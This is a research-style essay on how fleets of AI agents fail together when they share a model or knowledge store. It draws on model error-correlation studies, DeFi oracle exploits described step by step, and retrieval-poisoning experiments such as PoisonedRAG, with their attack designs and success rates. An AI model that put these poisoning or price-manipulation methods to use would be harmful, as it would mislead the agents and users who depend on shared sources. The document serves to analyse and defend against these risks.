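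The assumption can fail, because the owner of a large store has more reason to pay for reviewers, and every check adds to the attacker's cost. If spending on protection grew in proportion to the fleet and raised the attacker's cost at the same rate, a large fleet would be no more attractive to attack than a small one. But owners may not spend that much. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, institutions that can infect one another spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to the others. A public store that many companies read plausibly has the same problem.

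Deference also varies with the model and the question. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model adopts a source's errors more often when they match answers it was already likely to give. An attacker can therefore raise deference by choosing a falsehood that is plausible to the model, such as a version number slightly above the current one.

The attacker's gain may not grow in proportion to the size of the fleet. If all 1,000 agents hold the same password, compromising more than one of them adds nothing. A larger fleet also makes the false entry more likely to be discovered. If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of noticing and reporting it, at least one of 1,000 agents would do so 63% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always would. But copies of one model tend to notice or miss the same things, so adding agents would raise the chance of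 discovery much less than if they were independent.

### Joint failure with the same average

Suppose 1,000 agents answer a question, and each independently has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. On average, 10 agents will err, and the chance that more than 25 will is less than 1 in 10,000.

Suppose all 1,000 agents instead copy their answers from a shared store that is wrong on 1% of questions. The average is still 10 errors per question, but no agent is wrong on 99 out of 100 questions, and all of them are wrong on the remaining one. A test that reports only the average error rate would give the two fleets the same score.

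If every error does the same damage, the two fleets suffer the same total damage in the long run. Joint failure is worse when total damage grows faster than the number of errors. A company might be able to rebuild 10 compromised machines during normal operation but have to shut down if it loses 1,000. Backup agents that read the same store fail at the same moment as the agents they should replace. A majority vote of 1,000 independent agents would practically never be wrong, but agents that copy the store all vote the same way, so their majority is wrong 1% of the time, just like a single agent.

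### The effective number

The effective number of a group of N agents is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. It is 0 if one agent's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's error has variance σ², the average of N errors has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. The effective number is the n that makes the two variances equal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling.

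Even a small correlation between agents sharply reduces the effective number of independent agents in a large fleet. A thousand agents are equivalent to 91 independent ones if the correlation ρ is 0.01, about 10 if it is 0.1, and 1.4 if it is 0.7. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a fleet of any size is equivalent to at most 10 independent agents.

Suppose a shared store is wrong on a fraction s of questions, each agent independently adopts the store's answer with probability d, and the agents make no other mistakes. One agent errs with probability sd, and two agents both err with probability sd². The correlation between their errors is therefore d(1 − s)/(1 − sd), which is almost exactly d when the store is rarely wrong. If 1,000 agents defer 80% of the time to a store that is wrong on 1% of questions, they are equivalent to about 1.25 independent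 agents. If they defer 10% of the time, they are equivalent to about 10.

In this calculation, using different models for the agents matters only to the extent that some models defer less to the shared source. Real agents also make mistakes of their own, which lower the correlation between their failures unless those mistakes are shared too.

Nagaraj and Lee describe the same limit for monitoring systems: if five monitors all read one log, a forged log deceives all five.

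### How correlated language models are

Agents that share a store often share a model too, and most available measurements concern models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, a public ranking of models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

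Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even when their companies and architectures differed. No public information connects Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who picked them for diversity would have got almost none.

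Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated.

Agreement on wrong answers is a different quantity from ρ, so it cannot go into the formula for the effective number. Several later studies measured ρ. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. All ten ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their errors had a correlation ρ of 0.70, which made them worth 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone, and the market's accuracy stayed about the same with 5, 20 or 40 agents.

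The correlation came partly from preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that people or other models rate highly. In one model family, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The study used only two-option questions from a test built around popular misconceptions, and shared misconceptions may have inflated the result.

Mixing models helps to a limited extent. In the same study, agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2 independent agents. Kohli found nearly the same effective number for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority verdicts of 100 people as the right answers, and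 those people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the corresponding effective number for human annotators was 5.8.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.91 between one small model's repeated answers to estimation problems and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from different models carried about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. The study could not separate the effects of shared training text from those of the questions themselves.

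Newer models also fail together. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model judged the same teammate in a cooperative task. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, they were all wrong 3.5 times as often. Most of the excess arose because some teammates were harder to judge than others, and switching models does not remove that difficulty.

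How often two models accept the same false claim depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation between their errors, so lower correlation does not always mean fewer shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for this. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept 1% of them when their errors are independent and 3.7% when the correlation is 0.3.

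Pairing a model with one that is less similar but also less accurate can leave the two accepting as many of the same false claims as before. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

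### Shared forecasting errors and their effect on people

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examines whether models from competing companies make the same forecasting errors and whether people adopt them. In the first of its three studies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models were equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, while the formula above gives 1.2. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, but the correlation was still 0.78 after removing the questions where this seemed likely.

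Part of this correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false beliefs. The correlation does show that averaging the three models removes little error, but not that they hold the same false beliefs.

The second study followed 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but Spiro could explain this by both moving towards the truth. Any remaining influence was too small to detect. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the models had no influence. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their forecasts were much more accurate than the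 models'. Less experienced people might defer to the models more.

The third study compared the subjects on which people and models made mistakes. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject categories. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with so few categories the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. If so, a model may repeat a mistake that the person consulting it already makes.

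### A test in which the models shared their evidence

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* studies a setup closer to a shared knowledge base. Three models from different developers decided how 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi had turned out. For each question, a search service retrieved up to ten documents, and all three models received the same set.

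The best single model was right on 82.4% of questions, and a majority vote of the three models was right on 82.9%. If the models had erred independently, the majority should have reached about 91%. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. The correct answer was yes, but none of the ten documents mentioned him, and all three models answered no. A fourth model with the same documents would probably also have answered no.

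The models were still right more often when they all agreed, on 88% of those questions compared with 58% of the rest. When they agreed and were highly confident, which happened on 47% of all questions, they were right 98% of the time. These figures come from ordinary search results, but an attacker who planted a convincing false document in the shared set could produce confident agreement on a wrong answer.

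In a second arrangement, the models read one another's arguments before giving a final answer, and accuracy fell to 76%. The study attributes this to confident but wrong models persuading the others, but its counts do not support that. Of the 88 answers that changed after the discussion, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of only two correct answers. Most of the drop must have occurred before the models saw each other's arguments, so the result is poor evidence about the effect of debate.

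| Study | Group | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents on one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents on different model families | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Spiro | 3 models from 3 companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
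| *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* | 3 models with the same documents | 0.60 on average | 1.4 |

The tasks and the definitions of error differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the groups. Most of these studies measured what models have in common, such as training data and methods, and did not vary what the models read. Even the Kalshi test can't separate the effect of these common traits from the effect of reading the same documents, because it had no version in which each model searched for its own. A direct test of a shared source would give identical agents either one store or several independent ones and compare how correlated their errors are.

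The right remedy depends on whether agents fail together because they share a model or because they share a source. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank whose five fraud-detection agents all derive from one model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model misreads, all five agents approve the transactions, and their agreement looks like strong evidence that the transactions are legitimate. Switching some of the agents to a different model might fix this problem. It would do little if all the agents relied on the same false record, unless the new model were less likely to accept it.

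### The case for one store

A shared store also has advantages over separate sources. Its owner can check an entry once for all readers, so a review that costs $50 comes to five cents per agent in a fleet of 1,000. The owner can have contributors sign their entries, which shows who to ask when something is wrong. The owner can also correct a mistake for all future readers with one edit, but this does not undo what agents have already installed or copied into their own notes.

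Agents that read the open web separately are not necessarily independent. If they send similar queries to the same search engine, they will see many of the same pages, and those pages may have copied from one another. A false claim can then reach all the agents without review, and no single owner can remove it. The agents still risk failing together, but without the protection a well-run shared knowledge base could offer.

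A shared store's better accuracy can also outweigh the risk of joint failure. Suppose 1,000 agents that search the web err independently 3% of the time, while a reviewed store is wrong on 1% of questions and all its readers repeat its errors. The web readers make 30 errors per question on average, and the store's readers make 10. The store is the better choice unless each error in a joint failure does more than three times as much harm as a scattered one. The store may well be better for agents that draft answers, but simultaneous errors could easily pass that threshold when agents install software or move money. If the web readers' errors are correlated too, the comparison shifts further towards the store.

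However, the 1% figure has to include attacks, and a store's past accuracy is a poor guide to them because an attacker may wait until enough agents depend on the store. Testing the agents' answers can also miss errors already in the store. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) points out that a question may use only part of the shared information, so a group of agents can answer it correctly even if another part contains an error. That error can go unnoticed until a later task uses the part that contains it.

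The same study tested a compromise in which agents weigh their private evidence before reading the shared material. This raised accuracy from 45% to 61% when several agents held misleading information, and from 26% to 50% when the misleading information was spread across agents. The method requires agents to have some evidence of their own, which the agents in the identity-client example lacked.

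## Price oracle failures from Mango Markets to 2026

On 11 October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took more than $100 million in about half an hour from Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform on the Solana blockchain. The platform lent against the price of its own token, MNGO, and its oracle correctly reported what buyers were paying for it. Eisenberg did not break into the platform or forge a price. In 2026, attackers found other weak points: a nearly empty trading pool, forged price updates and the systems that deliver prices.

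### How the Mango Markets trade worked

Mango Markets let users bet on the price of MNGO through perpetual futures, contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. A user whose bet was winning could borrow other people's deposits against the profit, even before closing the bet. Eisenberg's trade had five steps:

1. Fund two wallets: Eisenberg opened two wallets on the platform and put about 5 million USDC into each. USDC is a token that tracks the dollar.
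2. Take offsetting positions: one wallet sold MNGO perpetuals and the other bought them, so a gain in one would be an equal loss in the other.
3. Raise the price: Eisenberg bought MNGO on the three exchanges that the oracle read.
4. Borrow: the wallet that had bought the perpetuals now showed a large profit. Eisenberg borrowed other users' deposits against it and withdrew them.
5. Reverse: Eisenberg then traded in the opposite direction.

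Offsetting positions were useful because the platform assessed each wallet separately. Suppose, in round numbers, that one wallet sells the other 100 million contracts at 4 cents, and the price rises to 50 cents. The buying wallet gains $46 million and the selling wallet loses the same amount, so their owner is no richer. But if the platform lends up to half of a wallet's profit, the owner can withdraw $23 million and abandon both wallets. The losing wallet holds only its original stake and can't pay what it owes, so the platform's depositors bear the loss.

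A flash loan would not have been enough, because it lasts for only one blockchain transaction and one of the three exchanges, AscendEX, matches trades outside the blockchain. Eisenberg therefore needed capital and had to keep the price high for some minutes. He later returned about $67 million under a deal that MNGO token holders voted to approve.

### An accurate price and a wrong value

Mango Markets took prices from three exchanges, but this gave little protection because Eisenberg bought on all three. A hundred additional honest reporters would have reported the same trades. The error came at the last stage of the pipeline, where the platform valued a huge position at the latest price.

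A price reflects a recent trade, which may have been small, but collateral is worth only what a lender could get by selling all of it. For example, a constant-product trading pool with 10 million tokens and $1 million gives a price of 10 cents. At that price, another 90 million tokens appear to be worth $9 million. Selling them all into the pool would multiply its token reserve by ten and cut its dollar reserve to a tenth, so the seller would receive $900,000. The sale could never bring in more than the pool's $1 million, however high the quoted price. A lender that accepted the quoted value would overestimate its collateral tenfold, even without an attack.

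Written entries can mislead in the same way. A software registry might correctly record that users have downloaded a package 50,000 times. If an agent takes that number as evidence that the package is safe, an attacker can deceive it by downloading the package 50,000 times. Checking the entry against the registry's logs would only confirm it. A shared store therefore needs to record what a fact is evidence for as well as whether it is correct, or the agents that read it need to be able to tell these apart.

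### United States v. Eisenberg

Eisenberg called the trade a successful and legal strategy. In 2024, a federal jury in Manhattan convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025, the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) describes the prosecution as the first US case tied to cryptocurrency manipulation.

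The commodities convictions failed on venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case in a district where an essential part of the crime took place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the government's two links between the crime and the Southern District of New York. A vendor working for AscendEX had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO because of the false price signal. The judge found that neither link showed that an essential part of the offences took place in the district. The ruling did not decide whether the trade was manipulation, and it left the Justice Department to choose whether to prosecute the two charges again.

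The wire fraud charge required a misrepresentation, but Eisenberg had mostly just traded. Prosecutors argued that pressing the platform's "borrow" button implied a promise to repay and that the collateral was valuable. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains why the judge rejected both arguments. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its borrow function obliged anyone to repay. The platform measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

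The judge's second reason depends on the oracle having worked and given the platform a real market price. If Eisenberg had sent the platform a forged price instead, prosecutors could have cited it as the false statement.

The government has appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, prosecutors argued that "borrow" plainly conveys an intent to repay. They also cited the platform's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and to keep a measure called the health ratio above zero until they had repaid the loan. They added that fraud does not require a written contract, and that people controlled the platform's software and could pause it, as they did after the attack. The user guide is their strongest point because it counters the judge's finding that borrowing carried no obligations, but it does not by itself show that Eisenberg misrepresented the collateral.

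Proponents of "code is law", the view that anything a blockchain program permits is allowed, count the acquittal as a victory, but it is a narrow one. Two of the three convictions failed because of where the case was brought, and the third because of what this platform had told its users. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) counts the ruling as one of three recent decisions that exposed a wider difficulty. When someone manipulates a market purely by trading, prosecutors have no false statement to cite, so they often argue that the conduct implied one.

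Other defendants have begun to rely on the ruling. James Peraire-Bueno and his brother face charges of deceiving automated trading programs on Ethereum with bait transactions. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors say the brothers switched the bait from a purchase to a sale and used an invalid signature to make software reveal the programs' orders. The defence cited Eisenberg's acquittal and argued that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order in which trades would happen.

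Juries still convict people who drain blockchain platforms. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that in October 2026 a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over the theft of more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance. That case did not involve an oracle. Someone who plants a false entry in a knowledge store would probably have a harder time than Eisenberg arguing that they misrepresented nothing, because the entry is a false statement.

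### Nostra and the nearly empty pool

In September 2026, an attacker borrowed about $3.5 million from Nostra, a lending platform on the Starknet network, against a token that was close to worthless. The token was NSTR, Nostra's own. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) pieces the attack together from Nostra's statement and the work of several security researchers. Eisenberg had to buy tokens on exchanges that other traders used, whereas this attacker created a new market and got the oracle to read it:

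1. Create a pool: the attacker opened a trading pool for NSTR and SolvBTC, a token linked to bitcoin, and put in about 1.5 SolvBTC at prices far from where NSTR actually traded.
2. Get the pool noticed: the reported size of the pool appears to have led GeckoTerminal, a website that tracks trading pools, to use it as a reference for NSTR.
3. Move the price: a small purchase in the pool raised its quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99.
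4. Wait for the oracle: the quote appears to have entered the price feed of Pragma, Nostra's oracle provider, less than 11 minutes after an accurate quote from another source. The oracle blended the two.
5. Borrow: Nostra's lending contract accepted the blended price.

An independent researcher who publishes as Sprunky calculated that the price used for the loan was about 8,306 times too high, and that the NSTR backing the loan was worth about $421. An error of that size is consistent with a simple average of two prices. If the real price was about 0.6 cents, the mean of that and $99 is about $49.50, which is more than 8,000 times the real price.

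Taking the median would not have helped, because the median of two values is normally their mean. Under the counting rule for Off-Chain Reporting, a median needs at least three values to tolerate a false one. With a second honest quote, the median would have stayed at about 0.6 cents. The oracle could also have refused to publish when its two quotes differed by a factor of more than 10,000, since no ordinary market movement explains such a gap.

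The attack was cheap because the attacker supplied the pool's reserves. The cost of manipulation is the money an attacker loses to a pool's owners by moving its price. An attacker who owns the reserves pays most of that money into their own pool and can withdraw it later. Weighting pools by their reported reserves may not prevent this, since the attacker's funds made the pool look large but sat far from the market price, where they would absorb few trades.

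Nostra had other evidence that the price was wrong. Outside trackers valued all the NSTR in circulation at about $550,000 that morning, and the platform lent more than six times that amount to a single account. Pragma says it had warned Nostra beforehand that the feed was high-risk. The security company GoPlus traced the attacker's purchases of NSTR to March and August, before the pool existed, but these would not have revealed the plan because buying a token is ordinary behaviour.

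Nostra announced the theft on 17 September, about 11 hours before outside researchers began publishing analyses. It had already paused lending, borrowing, withdrawals and liquidations, so depositors could not get their money out. By then or soon after, the attacker had moved about $1.9 million to Ethereum. On 23 September the market was still closed and Nostra had not published its own full account, so the explanation of how the false quote reached the oracle may change.

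An attacker could exploit a knowledge store in the same way. If the store's crawler accepts new websites based on an easily faked sign of importance, such as the number of pages that link to them, the attacker can build a new site and wait for the crawler to add it, without having to corrupt a trusted one.

### A faulty feed without an attacker

Eighteen months earlier, in March 2025, Nostra's oracle had overstated the value of two other tokens about threefold. Nostra paused borrowing against them and admitted that it had no fallback source for their prices. Rekt attributes this error to a different mechanism from the 2026 attack and mentions no attacker or loss.

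Leaving an error of this size in place would still have been dangerous. If a platform lends up to 75% of the value of collateral, a user with $100 of a token that the oracle values at $300 can borrow $225 and default, for a profit of $125. The user only has to notice the mistake, not manipulate the price. At this lending limit, defaulting becomes profitable once the oracle overstates the price by more than a third. The security of the lending contract therefore depends on its owner finding accidental errors before anyone else does.

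The same applies to a knowledge base with an outdated entry. If the entry contains instructions to download a library from a domain that the library's developers have abandoned, an attacker can register the domain and supply agents with a malicious package without writing to the knowledge base.

### Forged updates

Hydration, a blockchain for financial services that belongs to the Polkadot network, lost about $2.23 million in early December 2026. According to White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, an attacker forged a price update from Wormhole, a service that carries messages between blockchains. Hydration then valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, and the attacker borrowed against it. Hydration paused its network and offered the attacker 10% of the money as a reward for returning the rest.

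A contract that receives price updates should reject any without valid signatures from the expected senders. If that check fails, an attacker can write the published value directly, and the contract will use the forged price even if 31 reporters with independent sources agree on the right one. Bonzo Lend, a lending platform on the Hedera network, accepted a forged price update in July 2026. Nexus Mutual's code once had a similar weakness.

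Forging a price update can be much cheaper than moving a market, since the attacker need not buy anything at an inflated price and can choose any price. But a larger false price does not always bring a larger gain. Hydration valued the collateral at billions and lost about $2 million, because a borrower can take only what other users have deposited, and a pause can stop withdrawals before those deposits run out. Mango Markets lost far more from a much smaller price error.

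Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' attack on a knowledge graph most resembles these cases, because they wrote false records directly into the graph. Signed entries would make such an attack harder, as long as the software checks every signature and the keys stay secret.

### Compromised price infrastructure at Ostium

In July 2026, an attacker took $23.75 million from Ostium, a trading platform on the Arbitrum network. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the attacker compromised the systems outside the blockchain that supplied Ostium's prices and passed off illegitimate price reports as valid. The attacker then opened and closed large positions in quick succession to create artificial profits.

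Suppose the true price of an asset is $100. An attacker who controls the price reports submits $90, buys $10 million of the asset at that price, submits $100, and sells for a profit of about $1.1 million. No outside market has moved, so a monitoring service has no unusual trades to detect. The attacker can repeat this until someone notices or there is no money left to take.

The profits came from a vault in which investors had deposited money to take the other side of traders' bets. Ostium kept traders' collateral and existing positions in separate contracts, which the attack did not directly affect. This separation limited who lost money but did not stop the false prices. Ostium halted trading and promised a full analysis. The attacker exchanged the stolen USDC for ether and sent it through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from.

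Signatures give limited protection against this kind of attack. They show that a report was signed with a particular key, but an attacker who controls the system that uses the key can sign false reports. A company that automatically builds a knowledge base from its internal systems faces the same risk. If an attacker takes over the software that imports documents, false entries will have the correct author, format and signature.

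The main cases failed at different points, and additional sources would have helped in only some of them:

| Incident | Stage that failed | What went wrong | Amount | Would more independent sources have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango Markets, October 2022 | Source and action | Real trades inflated the price, and the platform treated it as the value of a large position | Over $100 million | Only by making the price more expensive to move |
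| Nostra, September 2026 | Source and aggregation | The oracle blended an accurate quote with one from the attacker's pool | About $3.5 million | Yes, one more honest quote and a median |
| Hydration, December 2026 | Published entry | The platform accepted a forged update | About $2.23 million | No |
| Ostium, July 2026 | Reporter | An attacker compromised the systems that supplied prices | $23.75 million | Not unless separate systems delivered their prices |

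### One wrong price, many accounts

In each of the attacks on Mango Markets, Nostra, Hydration and Ostium, one attacker exploited a false or misleading price. The November 2020 liquidations on the lending platform Compound were closer to a fleet failure, because the price harmed many users who had no part in moving it. DAI, a token designed to stay at one dollar, briefly rose to about $1.30 on Coinbase Pro, the exchange that supplied Compound's DAI price, so Compound treated everyone who had borrowed DAI as owing about 30% more. Liquidators closed out loans worth roughly $90 million. It remains unclear whether the price rose because of deliberate manipulation or a burst of ordinary buying.

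Suppose a platform lets users owe up to 75% of the value of their collateral. A borrower with $200 of ether can owe up to $150 and has borrowed 120 DAI. When DAI is worth $1, the debt is $120 and the loan is safe. If the oracle wrongly prices DAI at $1.30, the debt appears to be $156, and anyone may liquidate part of the loan.

If a liquidator repaid 60 DAI, Compound would count it as $78 and, with a 5% bonus, give the liquidator $81.90 of ether. If DAI were really worth a dollar, the borrower would lose almost $22 of ether beyond the debt repaid. The liquidations stood after the price of DAI returned to normal.

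Borrowers who had left a large enough margin escaped. In this example, a price of $1.30 affects everyone who has used more than about 77% of their borrowing limit, while a price of $1.10 would affect only those above 91%. Agents could have margins too, if some required more evidence than others before acting on an entry. Identical agents with identical instructions lack this variety, so an entry that convinces one is likely to convince most of them.

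Compound also differs from a fleet of agents because a single program applied the price to every account, so no separate decision could have gone differently. An agent can notice that an entry is implausible, and one that asked why a token designed to be worth a dollar had risen 30% might have waited before acting. Liquidators had no reason to make their software wait, because they profited from the error.

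### How common oracle attacks are

*Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises a study of flash-loan attacks by the criminologist Tim Hall and the risk analyst Remo Stieger, published in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. Hall and Stieger searched 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and found 72 such attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with total losses of $1.211 billion. They sorted the attacks into 14 types, some of which manipulate a platform's price feed while the others exploit flaws in its program logic.

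Logic flaws accounted for 28% of flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that. The increase would probably look much smaller without two large attacks in the later period, because the percentages measure money rather than the number of attacks. The largest attack took $197 million from the lending platform Euler in 2023, and another took $181 million from the currency project Beanstalk in 2022 by exploiting its voting system. Together they make up 31% of all losses in the study, and attacks that stole at least $10 million caused over 88%. Another possible explanation for the increase is that platforms improved their oracles and attackers looked for weaknesses elsewhere, which would mean that a known weakness can become harder to exploit.

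The study also can't show that oracle failures in general have declined. Price manipulation still caused about 45% of flash-loan losses in the later period. Flash loans were involved in only 72 of the 254 successful attacks on blockchain finance that the researchers counted, and in 18% of the losses. Neither Mango Markets nor Nostra was a flash-loan attack, so a platform protected only against price changes within a single transaction would have remained vulnerable to both.

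Recent incidents suggest that oracles are one weakness among many. White's running log of cryptocurrency failures lists four thefts between 22 November and 3 December 2026, with combined losses of almost $20 million. Only the theft from Hydration, which accounted for about a ninth of the losses, involved a price oracle. In the other three, attackers created tokens they were not entitled to or inflated their own balance. Four incidents selected by one person are too few to establish a trend.

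None of these sources gives the probability that an attack on an oracle succeeds. Case reports start from losses, so they omit failed attempts and errors that nobody exploited. An attacker can simulate a trade first and never submit one that would lose money. If a flash-loan attack does fail, the blockchain reverses the whole transaction, and no victim has a loss to report. Few case reports therefore cover defences that worked. For example, Chainlink's records for ether contain prices in the billions of dollars that the median excluded. Zhai and colleagues found them only because they collected every price report over four years instead of starting from thefts.

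Hall and Stieger, who call the attacks "not existential", found only one six-month period in which losses exceeded 0.5% of the total value borrowed through flash loans. This percentage helps measure the harm to flash lending as a whole, but it is a poor measure of the danger to a platform with a weak oracle, because most flash loans have nothing to do with attacks.

Case reports are also poor evidence about fleets of agents. In each of the Mango Markets, Nostra, Hydration and Ostium cases, a single platform acted on the bad price, and its depositors or investors shared the loss. Even on Compound, all the accounts followed the rules of one program. To estimate how many separately run agents would act on the same false entry, researchers have to plant such entries and observe the agents.

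## Experiments with poisoned document collections

Researchers test poisoning by planting false documents in a collection and asking a model questions about them. In the experiments described here, agents read the collection but do not write to it, so the attacker has to add documents from outside. In the best-known experiment, planting five false passages per question in a collection of 2.7 million led the model to give the attacker's answer 97% of the time. But the model had almost no correct passages to read in that experiment, and the attack succeeded much less often in later experiments that supplied more correct passages.

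### The retrieval and generation conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a false document must meet. It must rank among the few passages, often five, that the search returns for the question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the answer the attacker wants (the generation condition).

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only echoes the question will rank high without persuading the model of anything, while a persuasive false article may be worded so differently from the question that the search never returns it. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each false passage in two parts, one for each condition. They also tested the parts separately on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer:

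| Content of the false passages | Share of retrieved passages that were false | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part that matches the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only the false claim | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

With a single false document, the success rate is the chance that the search returns the document multiplied by the chance that the model then accepts it. In the identity-client example, the first chance is close to 100%, so the attack would fail only if the model rejected the document.

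### PoisonedRAG

The PoisonedRAG study appeared online in February 2024 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Zou and colleagues tested the attack on NQ and HotpotQA, which use Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, which uses web pages. They picked 100 questions with short factual answers for each collection. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each question and wrote false passages to support it, and the researchers added five of these passages per question to the collection. The attacker knew the exact questions but could not read the collection or query the system. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from NQ, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. With GPT-4, the rates were 97%, 93% and 92%.

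The NQ collection has 2,681,468 genuine passages, so the five false ones added for each question made up 0.00019% of the total. A batch of ten questions took 50 false passages, or 0.0019%. In a larger collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, five false passages per question still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

A large collection gives little protection because its millions of passages on other subjects never outrank the false ones in a search. The attack's success depends more on the share of false passages among those the model reads, which was 96% on NQ. The 97% success rate therefore mostly shows how a model answers when nearly all its evidence is false and supports the same answer.

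The attack also affects only the questions it targets. To corrupt the answers to 1,000 questions, an attacker would need 5,000 passages. That is still less than 0.2% of the NQ collection, but it gives the owner more chances to notice the attack.

### Correct documents beside the false ones

When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve more than five passages, the additional ones were genuine and the attack's success rate fell. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) examined this effect more thoroughly in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran 13 attacks on five standard question sets, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. They then made two expanded versions of each set, one with a medium number of correct passages added to the collection and one with a large number.

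In the original NQ collection, the search found only one correct passage for most questions, which left room for false ones. The table shows what happened to three of the attacks as Zhang and colleagues added correct passages. The share of retrieved passages that were false is in brackets:

| Attack | Original NQ | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
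| Instruction to give the wrong answer | 94% (91%) | 16% (20%) | 8% (8%) |
| CorruptRAG, which presents the wrong answer as an update | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |

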